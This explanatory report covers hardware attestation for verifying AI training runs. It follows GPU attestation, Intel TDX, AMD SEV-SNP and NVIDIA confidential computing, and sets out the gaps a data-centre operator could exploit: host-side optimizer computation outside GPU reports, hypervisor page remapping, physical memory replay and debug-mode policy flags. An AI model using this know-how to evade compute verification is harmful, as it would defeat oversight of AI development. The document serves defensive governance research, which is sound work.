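# Extending hardware attestation from AI accelerators to host CPUs and system memory

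## What does hardware attestation prove, and why does the host processor matter?

In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement that identifies the chip and the software it loaded at startup. Anyone who receives the statement can check the signature remotely, without trusting the machine's owner. Companies that rent cloud servers use attestation to confirm that a server runs the software they chose before they send it confidential data. AI governance researchers have proposed that regulators or treaty partners could also check a developer's account of a training run against signed statements from the chips in the data centre.

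Most of these proposals centre on the accelerator, the chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI training, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that accelerators are an attractive target because they are rare and a few companies control the supply. It cites an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them would barely affect the rest of computing. But every AI server also has a host, which consists of general-purpose processors (CPUs) and the system memory attached to them. Data centres of every kind use such processors, so they are awkward to regulate and easy to overlook.

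### From a key in the chip to a checked report

The procedure begins in the factory, where the chip maker fuses a unique secret key into each chip and issues a certificate that ties the key to the chip. In NVIDIA's GPUs, according to Microsoft, a small component called the hardware root of trust receives this identity and certificate during manufacturing. The fused key usually certifies a separate attestation key, which signs the reports, as Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*.

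When the machine starts, it measures what it loads. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short string of digits computed from a piece of software or a configuration. Changing one bit of the input produces a different string. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the attestation architecture of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes the usual order. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating-system kernel, and the kernel can then measure an application. Each stage records the next one before starting it, so a tampered kernel cannot erase the record that it was loaded.

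Later, someone asks the chip for a report and sends a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before. The chip puts the nonce, the measurements and some details of its firmware into one document and signs it. This is the attestation report, which Intel calls a "quote". The nonce prevents an attacker from reusing a good report from an earlier request.

The recipient must then follow a chain of certificates from the attestation key up to the chip maker's root certificate, because a signature alone shows only that some key signed the measurements. NVIDIA supplies such a chain for each identity key in its data-centre hardware. The recipient must also compare the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes that approved software should produce. NVIDIA runs a public service that provides these values for its GPU drivers and firmware, as an IETF wiki page documents.

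A report that passes both checks proves something quite narrow. In NVIDIA's own description, it establishes that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. A matching hash identifies a program without vouching for it: somebody still has to read the source code, and confirm that this source really compiles to the program with that hash. The measurement also dates from the moment of loading. Gloria Z points out that an attacker who compromises the kernel after start-up could swap libraries or alter configuration files while the launch measurement stays the same. Settings that the measurement leaves out, such as environment variables, can change what a correctly measured program does. (Some writers use the word "attestation" more widely. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* applies it to assurances about a model's fairness or robustness, and a hardware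 report contains nothing of that kind.)

### Protected environments and the parties who rely on them

Attestation can show what a machine loaded, but that record is of little use if other software can tamper with the program after it loads. Chip makers therefore combine attestation with a trusted execution environment (TEE), which uses hardware to isolate a program and its memory from other software on the machine. A common design encrypts data as it leaves the processor for the memory chips, using a key that no software can read. Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX had tight memory limits and needed programs built specifically for them, which ruled out most AI work.

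Confidential virtual machines removed much of that obstacle. A hypervisor is the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and it can normally read all their memory. A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine that runs as a TEE. The hypervisor still allots it memory and devices but can read only encrypted data. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP provide this on server CPUs, and recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential-computing mode with their own keys and attestation reports.

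In a governance setting, the prover is the party that runs the data centre and claims to comply with some rule, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. The verifier can rely on an attestation service, which is software that checks the signed evidence and issues a result, instead of examining raw signatures itself. Intel describes one service of its own and one of NVIDIA's. In the standards, Birkholz and colleagues call the service the "Verifier" and the party that acts on its result the "Relying Party", so "verifier" means different things in the engineering documents and the governance literature.

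Commercial users and governance verifiers also distrust different parties. A cloud customer chooses the software but rents the machine, and distrusts its operator. A governance verifier distrusts the prover, who chooses the software, owns the machine and can open the case. Gloria Z hopes that governance can take most of its technology from commercial products, but still counts physical access by the audited party among the serious difficulties.

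### An example server

NVIDIA's DGX B300, a current server for AI training, is a useful example throughout. The table uses NVIDIA's specifications, along with the core count from Supermicro's *CPU Information*, the GPU-to-GPU link speed from NVIDIA's description of the same GPU platform, and a host link figure from *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

| Part | In the example server | Use in training |
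|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 B300s with 288 GB of memory each, 2.3 TB in all | Most of the arithmetic |
| CPUs | 2 Intel Xeon 6776Ps with 64 cores each | Operating system, hypervisor, training program |
| System memory | 2 TB, expandable to 4 TB | Data batches, checkpoints, sometimes optimizer state |
| Links between GPUs | NVLink, 1.8 TB/s per GPU | Exchange of results within the server |
| Links between host and GPUs | PCIe, about 128 GB/s per GPU | Data and commands to the GPUs, results back |
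| Cluster network | 8 cards at 800 Gb/s each | Exchange of results with other servers |

NVIDIA ships the machine with a version of Ubuntu. An operator who wants virtual machines adds a hypervisor, and the example assumes one. According to NVIDIA's specifications, the successor model, the DGX Rubin NVL8, has new GPUs but the same pair of Xeon processors, so the host side of the example should stay representative for a while.

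A GPU can exchange data with its neighbours about fourteen times faster than with the host. NVIDIA also attaches the cluster network cards directly to the GPUs, so GPUs in different servers can exchange results without going through system memory. Engineers who design training software try to keep heavy traffic off the host link, which limits how much work the host can usefully do.

### What the host does during training

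Training repeats one cycle many thousands of times. The GPUs run a batch of examples through the model and compute gradients, which indicate how each weight should change to reduce the error. An optimizer, a rule for turning gradients into updates, then adjusts the weights.

The host's CPUs keep this cycle going. They read training data from storage, prepare the batches, copy them to the GPUs and launch the operations that the GPUs carry out. From time to time they also save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the rest of the training state from which the run can resume. Intel (2026) describes the host's work as orchestration, scheduling and data movement. A slow host leaves very expensive GPUs idle. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) lists the host's overhead in launching GPU work among the things its developers set out to reduce.

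*FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) describes a training server very close to the example, with eight GPUs, 192 CPU cores and about 2 TB of system memory. The model looks up some of its inputs in a large fixed table in host memory. The GPUs sat idle for about 540 milliseconds in every small batch while the CPUs did the lookup, until Yao and He let the GPUs read the table directly. The project also gives the host a job that older accounts of training leave out. It trains the model to repair software through reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. The model's commands and tests run in isolated environments on the CPUs of three further servers, with up to 672 attempts in progress at once. In this kind of training, the reward typically depends on whether the tests pass, so a CPU computes the signal the model learns from.

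Some training software also moves the optimizer to the host. Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, which take up a lot of GPU memory even while the GPUs are doing other work. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) introduced a way to free that space, and *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026) describes the sequence. The weights and optimizer state start in host memory. The CPU copies the latest weights to the GPU, the GPU computes gradients and sends them back as it produces them, and the CPU then updates the weights for the next cycle.

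MegaTrain (Yuan et al.) keeps all persistent state in host memory and streams the model through the GPU one layer at a time. It trained models of up to 120 billion parameters (weights) with a single GPU and 1.5 TB of system memory. The CPU performs the whole weight update because the Adam optimizer needs only a few operations per weight but must access all of its stored state, and moving that state across the host link would take longer than doing the arithmetic on the CPU.

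Other systems use the host only for storage. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a mode that keeps optimizer state in host memory between updates and moves it back to the GPU for the update. Yao and He likewise hold about 1.4 TiB of weights, gradients and optimizer state on the host but run the main part of the update on the GPUs. The distinction matters to a verifier because a host used for storage holds numbers that determine the next version of the model, while a host that runs the update also computes that version.

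### How much fits in host memory

The memory requirement follows from a simple count. In the standard accounting of *ZeRO* (2019), Adam needs a 32-bit copy of each weight, a 32-bit running average of its gradients (the momentum) and a 32-bit running average of their squares (the variance). That is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 bytes per parameter. For a model with 70 billion parameters:

70 × 10⁹ parameters × 12 bytes = 840 × 10⁹ bytes = 840 GB

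The example server has 2 TB of system memory, so the optimizer state takes up less than half of it. Adding 16-bit copies of the weights and gradients brings the count to 16 bytes per parameter, a convention that *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) also follows, and the total to 1,120 GB, which still fits. Yuan and colleagues also calculate 840 GB for a model of this size, but the match with the optimizer state figure is a coincidence. They count 16-bit weights and gradients and the two running averages, and leave out the 32-bit copy of the weights.

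Yao and He could not fit both AdamW, a variant of Adam, and the lookup table on their server. At 16 bytes for each of roughly 129 billion parameters, AdamW would have needed 1,922 GiB of the 1,937 GiB available, so they chose an optimizer with a smaller state.

The CPU can also run the update fast enough to be tolerable when each cycle processes a large batch. *SuperOffload* (2025) reports that optimized CPU code takes 0.6 to 0.8 seconds to run an Adam update on 8 billion parameters. If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, 70 billion would take five to seven seconds, which would slow training considerably if batches were small.

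The largest training runs do not necessarily work this way. Offloading appeals most to developers with few GPUs, since a developer with thousands can spread the optimizer state across them. The host link and host memory also limit offloading. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) estimates that eight GPUs offloading their intermediate results at full speed would send about 3 TB/s to host memory, more than a two-processor host can handle. Still, a 70-billion-parameter model is a substantial model, and a single ordinary server can hold its entire optimizer state in host memory, which a GPU-based check would not cover.

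The eight GPUs are roughly 40 to 60 times faster than the two CPUs. By NVIDIA's figures, the GPUs perform about 18 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. The CPUs perform 0.30 to 0.47 × 10¹⁵, based on Supermicro's core counts and clock speeds and the 1,024 operations per core per cycle that Intel quotes. Nobody would choose to train a large model on the CPUs alone, but a large data centre has enough of them to matter. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs and a limit of 10²⁴ operations, taken from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That data centre would have 1,250 servers like the example, and at peak speed their CPUs would pass the limit in three to five weeks. Real training would take longer because the CPUs would run well below peak speed.

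The optimizer update needs very little of this capacity. Yao and He count six GPU operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the forward and backward passes. A batch of a million tokens therefore takes about six million operations per weight, while Adam's update takes only a handful. A verifier who measured only the amount of computation would miss the update entirely, even though it produces every weight of the finished model in an offloaded run.

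### What a report from the GPU leaves out

A GPU's attestation report contains nothing about what the CPU computed. The fields that NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists for the result of a GPU check describe the GPU's state. They include the driver and firmware versions, whether the measurements match the reference values, and whether the nonce matches. The GPU will compute gradients for any batch the host sends it, and its measurements don't depend on the batch.

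Suppose a prover declares that it is training a particular model on a particular dataset, with the optimizer running on the host, and every GPU in the server returns a valid report. The host program could still use a different dataset, alter the weights between cycles, or merge in updates from an undeclared run without changing any measurement in the GPUs' reports.

The governance boundary is the set of processors and memory whose use the verifier can check. If only the GPUs attest, the host CPU and its memory are outside the boundary, and the verifier can't see computation there. Joint attestation of the CPU and the GPU is an attempt to bring the host inside. The components for this are already on sale. The Xeon processors in the example support TDX, and Intel advertises confidential computing across the data paths between CPU and GPU. A workload certificate, which is a signed record of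 the code, model and data behind a computation, could in principle build on these features.

Four gaps, in coverage, trust, speed and deployment, separate these products from a boundary that a verifier could rely on. First, a report on a confidential virtual machine describes only that virtual machine, and as Gloria Z observes, the hypervisor could start a second one beside it that bypasses all monitoring. Second, the prover has physical possession of the hardware, and anyone who obtained the chip maker's signing keys could produce valid reports without a chip. Third, the host link is already a bottleneck even without encryption. Fourth, joint attestation works only if the CPU, GPU, firmware and hypervisor all support it and the owner has switched it on.

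## How do Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP isolate and measure a virtual machine?

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP both keep the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's memory or altering it unnoticed. They also protect the virtual machine's registers, which hold the values the processor is working on. Neither protects availability, because the hypervisor still schedules the virtual machine and can stop it at any time.

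Encrypting memory does not stop the hypervisor from tampering with it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes four attacks that work without the encryption key. The hypervisor decides which physical page of memory stands behind each address that the guest (the software inside the virtual machine) uses. It could point an address at a different page, restore an old encrypted copy of a page, map two addresses to the same page, or overwrite a page with random bytes. The guest would then compute with wrong data, even though nobody had read any of it. Many of the mechanisms in TDX and SEV-SNP exist to block or detect these attacks.

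### Intel TDX: a signed module between hypervisor and guest

Intel calls a protected virtual machine a trust domain. The hypervisor cannot manage one directly and has to send requests to the TDX module, which is software that Intel writes and signs. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) explains that the module runs on the ordinary processor cores in a special mode called Secure Arbitration Mode (SEAM). Separate instructions switch a core into the module from the hypervisor and from the guest. The module occupies a reserved range of memory that the processor closes to all software outside SEAM, including the hypervisor and the machine's boot firmware.

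Two loaders, both signed by Intel, put the module in that memory. The first runs in the processor's internal memory and verifies the second, which stays in the reserved range. The second checks the module's signature and version number, hashes the module and records the hash for later reports. Intel publishes the source code of the module and the loaders, but users still have to trust that the signed version matches it. Another component, MCHECK, verifies the platform's configuration. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues at Google, 2026) does not cover MCHECK because its source was unavailable. It reports that version 1.5 added 34,862 lines of code to the module, and it describes one flaw, since fixed, that let a hypervisor take over a trust domain completely.

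The module's main job is to control address translation. A guest uses its own numbering of memory, and a page table converts each guest address into a location in the machine's real memory. TDX gives every trust domain two such tables:

- The secure page table covers private memory. The module maintains it, and the hardware encrypts it with the trust domain's own key.
- The shared page table covers memory that the guest opens to the hypervisor, for example to exchange network and disk data. The hypervisor controls it.

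One bit in the guest's address selects the table. The module also records the owner of every physical page, so it can block the assignment of one page to two trust domains. The hypervisor chooses which free pages to give the guest, but the guest must accept a page before using it.

Each trust domain has a random memory encryption key that never leaves the processor. The upper bits of a physical address contain a number that selects the key, and software outside SEAM triggers an error if it uses a number that belongs to a trust domain. The hardware also keeps an ownership bit for each 64-byte cache line, the unit in which processors read and write memory. If the hypervisor reads a line that belongs to a trust domain, it receives a fixed pattern such as all zeros. If it writes to the line, the ownership bit changes, so the guest's next read of that line triggers an error and the module shuts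 the trust domain down. A hostile hypervisor can therefore destroy the guest's data but cannot make the guest use an altered version.

### How TDX measures the guest and signs a quote

The hypervisor builds a new trust domain by asking the TDX module to copy in the first pages of memory. The module measures these pages and stores the result in a register called MRTD (measurement of trust domain). It hashes each page's address, and then the contents in blocks of 256 bytes, so a full 4 KB page takes 16 steps. The hypervisor requests each step, but the module computes the hashes, so a hypervisor that skips a block or loads different code produces a different MRTD. When the build is complete, the hypervisor tells the module to finalise the register, and nothing can change it afterwards.

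The first pages normally contain only virtual firmware, the small program that starts the guest's operating system. For everything later, TDX provides four runtime measurement registers (RTMRs), which start at zero. The guest cannot overwrite one. It can only extend it with a new value:

new RTMR = SHA-384(old RTMR followed by the new value)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function with a 48-byte output. Because each result depends on the one before, software that takes control later cannot erase an earlier entry. Cheng and colleagues give the usual contents of the registers:

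| Register | Usual contents |
|---|---|
| MRTD | Virtual firmware |
| RTMR 0 | Firmware data and configuration |
| RTMR 1 | Operating-system kernel, initial file system and boot parameters |
| RTMR 2 | Applications |
| RTMR 3 | Reserved |

To obtain evidence, the guest requests a local report from the module and supplies 64 bytes of data, typically containing the verifier's nonce. The processor adds the measurements, the module's hash and the version numbers of the security components. It then protects the report with a message authentication code, computed using a secret key inside the processor. This code can be checked only on the same machine, so a remote verifier needs a signature instead.

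TDX borrows the signature from SGX, Intel's earlier trusted execution environment, which protects part of a program in an area called an enclave. Two enclaves written by Intel run on the host, outside the guest. The quoting enclave has the processor check the local report and then signs it with an attestation key, which turns the report into a quote. The provisioning certification enclave vouches for that attestation key by signing it with the provisioning certification key (PCK), for which Intel issues a certificate. The verifier follows the chain from the top:

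Intel's certificate → PCK → attestation key → quote

The hypervisor may carry messages between the guest and the quoting enclave. It could block them, but any change to the local report would make the check fail.

The example server has two Xeon processors, each with its own fused secrets, but it needs a single identity. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) describes how the processors establish one. When someone first sets up the server, the processors agree on shared platform keys, and each stores a copy encrypted with its own hardware key. They also produce a signed list of the processors in the server. Intel's registration service checks this list before issuing a PCK certificate that covers both processors.

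Intel is working on another way to produce quotes, based on DICE, an industry method in which each stage of start-up derives keys and certificates for the next. Xu (2026) posted Linux patches for it, *Enable TDX Module Extensions and DICE-based TDX Quoting*, for initial review in May 2026. Intel's documentation still lists the matching specification, an extension to the TDX module, as a draft.

### AMD SEV-SNP: a separate processor and a table of owners

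AMD gives the most sensitive work to the AMD Secure Processor, a small ARM core that sits on the same piece of silicon as the main cores and starts before they do. It generates a memory key for each guest and loads it directly into the memory controller. It also measures new guests and signs attestation reports. The hypervisor can send it commands through a mailbox but cannot read its internal state.

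Unlike TDX, SEV-SNP lets the hypervisor keep editing the page tables that locate the guest's memory. The hardware checks the result of each translation against the reverse map table, which has a 16-byte entry for every 4 KB page of physical memory. Each entry records which guest owns the page, the guest address at which the page should appear, and whether the guest has accepted it. On a machine with 2 TB of memory, the table has about 490 million entries and takes up 7.8 GB, or 0.4% of the memory.

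Asad and colleagues trace an attack to show how the table works. Suppose a guest stores a secret at address A, which corresponds to physical page X. To change what the guest reads, the hypervisor assigns page Y to the same guest address and edits the page table to point there. The hardware marks every newly assigned page as not yet accepted, and only the guest can change that mark, so the guest's next read of A fails. Since the guest already accepted A once, it can conclude that the page was swapped, and it should stop. If it accepted A again, the hypervisor could then switch between X and Y at will.

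AMD's earlier versions had no reverse map table. The original SEV encrypted memory but exposed the registers whenever the guest paused, and SEV-ES encrypted the registers too. SEV-SNP keeps both protections. When the guest needs a service from the hypervisor, its own code copies only the necessary values into a shared page and checks the reply where it can.

SEV-SNP can also divide a guest internally, using four virtual machine privilege levels (VMPLs) numbered 0 to 3, with 0 the most powerful. The reverse map table holds separate read, write and execute permissions for each level. A small service module can run at level 0 while the guest's operating system runs at level 2, where even its kernel cannot read or alter the module. In a governance setting, the same arrangement could protect a monitoring program from an operating system that the prover's staff administer. Intel TDX has offered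 a similar division since version 1.5, using nested virtual machines inside a trust domain.

### The launch digest and AMD's signing keys

As the hypervisor loads a guest's first pages, the Secure Processor updates a running hash called the launch digest:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page, guest address, page type, VMPL permissions)

Loading the same pages in a different order or at different addresses changes AMD's launch digest. In a common setup, this digest covers more than Intel's MRTD because it includes the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's boot parameters as well as the firmware. It also includes the initial register values, which determine where the guest starts executing.

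The digest omits the contents of some pages. One holds secret keys that differ at every launch, so hashing them would make the digest impossible to predict. Another holds the hypervisor's description of the processor's features, which the guest has to check for itself.

A guest's owner can also sign the expected digest in advance, in a structure called the identity block. The Secure Processor aborts the launch if the actual digest differs. Later reports include a hash of the owner's signing key, so a verifier could keep a list of approved signers instead of every approved software version.

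The Secure Processor signs reports with one of two kinds of key. It derives one kind, the versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK), from secrets fused into the chip and from the firmware versions, so every chip has a different VCEK that changes with each firmware update. Knowing the VCEK for an old version does not help anyone compute the one for a new version, although researchers have extracted the underlying secret from an early generation of SEV-SNP chips. An AMD root key certifies an intermediate key for each processor family, and that key certifies the VCEK.

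Some cloud companies do not want customers to identify individual chips. For them, AMD offers the versioned loaded endorsement key (VLEK), which it derives from a seed held for each company and whose certificate contains no chip identifier. Asad and colleagues consider the VLEK and the VCEK equivalent as proof of genuine AMD hardware, but a verifier who needs to count servers, or to confirm that two reports came from different machines, should insist on the VCEK.

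### What the guest must record after launch

Neither launch measurement covers the training program, which is the software that matters most to a governance verifier, because the program usually sits on a disk that the guest opens after start-up. The dataset may also arrive over a network. Two guests with identical launch measurements could therefore train entirely different models.

On TDX, the guest can extend an RTMR with a hash of the training program before running it, and with a hash of the dataset's file list before reading the data. The verifier also needs a log of these entries, because the register contains only the final result. The verifier recomputes the chain from the log and compares it with the register to check that the log is complete and in order.

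An SEV-SNP report has one measurement field and no runtime registers. The guest can hash a list of later events and place the result in the 64 bytes it supplies for each report. It can also use a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that records start-up measurements in ordinary computers. If the virtual TPM runs at privilege level 0, the guest's operating system cannot tamper with its records.

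A different approach makes the launch measurement cover the disk indirectly. The disk's creator hashes every block and combines the hashes into a single root hash. If the boot parameters contain this root hash, the measured kernel can check each block it reads, and any altered file causes an error. This suits a fixed program but not a dataset chosen later.

The accuracy of all these records depends on the software that makes them. The TDX module, for example, adds whatever 48-byte value the guest provides, without checking that it matches a real file. A verifier can rely on an entry only if it trusts the firmware, kernel and recording program that ran before the entry was made, and is satisfied that they had not been compromised by then. Launch measurement does not depend on the guest in this way, because the TDX module or the Secure Processor computes it before the guest runs its first instruction.

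### How the memory encryption works

In both designs the memory controller encrypts data with AES-XTS, except that one older AMD generation uses a close relative called AES-XEX. AES scrambles 16 bytes at a time under a secret key. XTS adds a "tweak", a value that the hardware computes by encrypting the memory address with a further key:

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here P is 16 bytes of data, T is the tweak, E is AES encryption under the guest's key, C is the ciphertext, and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. Each address has its own tweak, so the same data encrypts differently at different addresses, and ciphertext copied to another address decrypts to nonsense.

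However, nothing in the formula changes over time, so if a guest writes the same 16 bytes to the same address twice, C is the same both times. An observer of the encrypted memory can therefore tell when a value returns to an earlier state. If a variable takes only two values, its block has only two possible ciphertexts, and an observer who learns which is which can read the variable from then on. Intel (2026) compares this to a codebook and notes that each cache line has four 16-byte blocks, each with its own codebook. Programmers can mix random values into sensitive data before every write, but this takes extra storage.

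Intel and AMD have closed this channel to the hypervisor. TDX returns a fixed pattern when other software reads a trust domain's memory, and recent AMD processors have an optional feature, ciphertext hiding, that stops the hypervisor from reading the encrypted data. These measures restrict only software, so they do not stop equipment attached to the wires between the processor and the memory from reading the encrypted data.

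Encryption also does not reveal whether anyone has changed the data, since altered ciphertext still decrypts, only to different bytes. One of TDX's two modes for detecting changes, logical integrity, relies on the ownership bit. It detects changes made by other software on the machine, but a person with direct access to the memory chips could change the data and set the bit to match.

Cryptographic integrity mode adds a message authentication code (MAC), a short check value that only the holder of a secret key can compute. The hardware calculates the MAC from the ciphertext, the tweak and the ownership bit, and checks it on every read. Cheng and colleagues give its length as 28 bits, while Intel's paper gives both 28 and 29. A random change would pass a 28-bit check about once in 270 million attempts. The hardware stores the MAC in memory normally used for error correction, so the check needs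 no extra memory traffic but leaves fewer bits for correcting ordinary memory faults.

SEV-SNP uses a reverse map table to stop the hypervisor from writing to a guest's pages. The table does not protect against someone altering the memory chips directly, and AMD's threat model excludes such physical attacks.

### Why neither design guarantees memory freshness

Memory freshness means that a read returns the latest value written. A MAC alone cannot provide it, because an attacker could record a line of ciphertext together with its MAC and later restore both at the same address. The old MAC matches the old data, so the check succeeds. *SecScale* (2024) describes this weakness in the server version of SGX, and Intel's table of guarantees lists no protection against physical replay in either TDX mode.

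Both TDX and SEV-SNP prevent the hypervisor from replaying old memory contents. Asad and colleagues write that an SEV-SNP guest always reads the value it last wrote or receives an error, but they mean this only against the hypervisor. That limit matters when the prover owns the server. If the optimizer runs on the host, a prover who could replay memory might restore old weights or optimizer state in the middle of training. The CPU would continue from the old values, and the attestation report would look the same.

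The first version of SGX, on desktop and laptop processors, detected physical replay. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) describes the method. Every 64-byte block had a version number that changed with each write, and the block's MAC depended on that number. An attacker who restored an old block would also have to restore its old version number. SGX prevented this by protecting the version numbers with a tree of further counters and keeping the top of the tree inside the processor, where the attacker could not change it.

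This worked because client SGX protected little memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, put the increase from client to server SGX at 512 MB to 1 TB. For the 2 TB in the example server, the cost of the old method would be considerable:

- Storage: a 64-bit version number takes up 8 bytes for every 64 bytes of data, or one eighth. For 2 TB that is 250 GB, before counting the MACs and the rest of the tree.
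- Memory traffic: Johnson and colleagues explain that each further level of the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight. Going from 512 MB to 2 TB is an increase of about 3,900 times, which takes four more levels (8⁴ = 4,096). A read may have to fetch and check an entry at each level.

Intel's engineers dropped the tree from server SGX for these reasons, leaving only a small encryption delay on each memory access. Client SGX protected confidentiality, integrity and freshness against both software and hardware attacks. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that server SGX offers only limited confidentiality against hardware attacks, though it still protects all three properties against software attacks. Intel kept replay protection on the link between two processors, where each end needs only a running count of messages rather than a counter for every line of memory.

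Freshness at this scale may still be possible. *Secure Scattered Memory* proposes a design that uses secret sharing, which splits data into pieces that are useless on their own. It reports replay protection with 10% more overhead than AES-XTS. TDX and SEV-SNP do not use such a scheme. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update cannot change the encryption engine in existing processors.

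### Checking one report

Consider a verifier who wants evidence about a guest on an AMD host. The check has six parts, adapted here from Asad and colleagues:

1. Nonce. The guest includes the verifier's nonce in the 64 bytes it supplies for the report, and the verifier checks that it matches. The guest can also include a hash of the public key for its network connection, which shows that the connection ends inside the attested guest.
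2. Certificate chain. The report states the chip's identifier and firmware versions, which the verifier uses to download the matching VCEK certificate from AMD. The verifier follows the chain up to AMD's root and compares the root with a copy obtained earlier, since an attacker on the network could substitute a false one. It also checks AMD's list of revoked certificates.
3. Signature. The verifier uses the public key in the VCEK certificate to check the signature over the first 672 bytes of the report, which contain all the fields that matter.
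4. Firmware version. The report includes the version that the signing key corresponds to. The verifier rejects anything below a chosen minimum, because old firmware may have known flaws.
5. Measurement. The verifier compares the launch digest with a value computed in advance from the approved firmware, kernel and boot parameters. Anyone who rebuilds these from source must get exactly the same bytes, and a single embedded timestamp would spoil the match.
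6. Policy flags. The verifier checks the conditions under which the guest runs. IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024) lists flags for debugging, for migration to other machines, and for requiring AES-256-XTS or ciphertext hiding. A separate field shows whether ciphertext hiding is active and whether the firmware completed its start-up check for memory addresses that overlap.

The last check is necessary because of the debug flag. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) includes debugging commands that decrypt and encrypt a guest's memory. If the policy allows debugging, the hypervisor can read and alter everything in the guest, even when the report passes the first five checks and shows a genuine chip, current firmware and approved software.

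The verifier performs the same checks on a TDX quote, but uses different fields. *SoK* (2025) describes how the quote carries the certificates for the attestation key and the PCK. The verifier compares the MRTD and the relevant RTMRs with reference values. It must also check the TDX module, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) lists the fields for the module's measurement and security version.

A server that passed attestation last month may fail today even if its software has not changed. When Intel fixes a flaw in a security component, it raises that component's security version number. Intel can then carry out a trusted computing base recovery, after which attestation reports a lower security level for unpatched machines. Swidowski and colleagues point out that customers can delegate these checks to an attestation service but remain responsible for deciding what to trust.

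### The two designs compared

| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| What enforces isolation | Intel-signed module on the main cores, in SEAM mode | Secure Processor, plus hardware checks on memory access |
| Control of address translation | Module maintains the secure page tables | Hypervisor edits the page tables; hardware checks them against the reverse map table |
| Division inside a guest | Nested virtual machines, from version 1.5 | Four privilege levels (VMPLs) |
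| Launch measurement | MRTD, usually the virtual firmware | Launch digest, often including the kernel and boot parameters |
| Later measurements | Four RTMRs | No hardware registers; virtual TPM or guest-supplied data |
| Signing key | Quoting enclave's attestation key, certified by the PCK | VCEK (one chip) or VLEK (one cloud company) |
| Memory encryption | AES-XTS | AES-XTS, or AES-XEX on one older generation |
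| Integrity against the hypervisor | Yes | Yes |
| Integrity against physical access | None in logical mode, partial with the MAC | No guarantee |
| Freshness against the hypervisor | Yes | Yes |
| Freshness against physical access | No | No guarantee |

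## How does a GPU join the processor's protected environment?

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The feature is also in Blackwell, the generation of the B300s in the example server, and in Blackwell's successor, Rubin. In confidential mode, a GPU encrypts its traffic to and from the host, blocks the hypervisor from its memory and signs a report about its state.

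### Why the GPU needs a confidential virtual machine

A GPU cannot provide this protection by itself. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) state that the server also needs an Intel CPU with TDX or an AMD CPU with SEV, and they recommend the newer SEV-SNP for AMD.

The driver is the program that configures the GPU, sends it work and holds the keys for the encrypted traffic between them. Training data and model weights also pass through the host before they reach the GPU. If the driver ran in the host's own operating system, an administrator could copy the data and the keys there, and the GPU's defences could not prevent it. NVIDIA's design therefore assigns the whole GPU to one virtual machine (called pass-through) and runs the driver inside it. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a Dell server whose host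 has no NVIDIA driver while the GPU is assigned to a guest virtual machine.

The GPU is then only as secure as the confidential virtual machine that uses it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) warns that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU, because the virtual machine has full power to configure it. Flaws in TDX and SEV-SNP therefore also affect the combined system.

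NVIDIA also offers Confidential Bare Metal. According to the Sina news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), NVIDIA launched it in October 2026 for developers of frontier models who run them on another company's dedicated servers and want to manage the software themselves. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists it alongside confidential virtual machines and confidential containers, but does not explain what isolates the host's memory in the bare-metal version. The start-up procedure that NVIDIA has documented in detail assumes a confidential virtual machine.

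### From reset to an accepted GPU

The host's administrator switches confidential mode on. *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* (Nertney, 2023) gives the command for the H100, which only privileged software on the host can use. The settings are on, off and "devtools". The devtools setting keeps the encryption but reopens the GPU's performance counters, which confidential mode normally disables because they could reveal what the GPU is doing. A new setting takes effect at the next reset. When attestation is used for governance, the prover controls this switch, so a verifier can demand confidential mode but cannot turn it on remotely.

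After the reset, several small processors inside the GPU start in sequence. Gu and colleagues take the order from a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer:

1. An external security chip, if the board has one.
2. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP), whose firmware both the external chip and the FSP's own read-only code check.
3. The GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources.
4. The Secure Processor (SEC2), which handles security tasks such as decrypting incoming commands.

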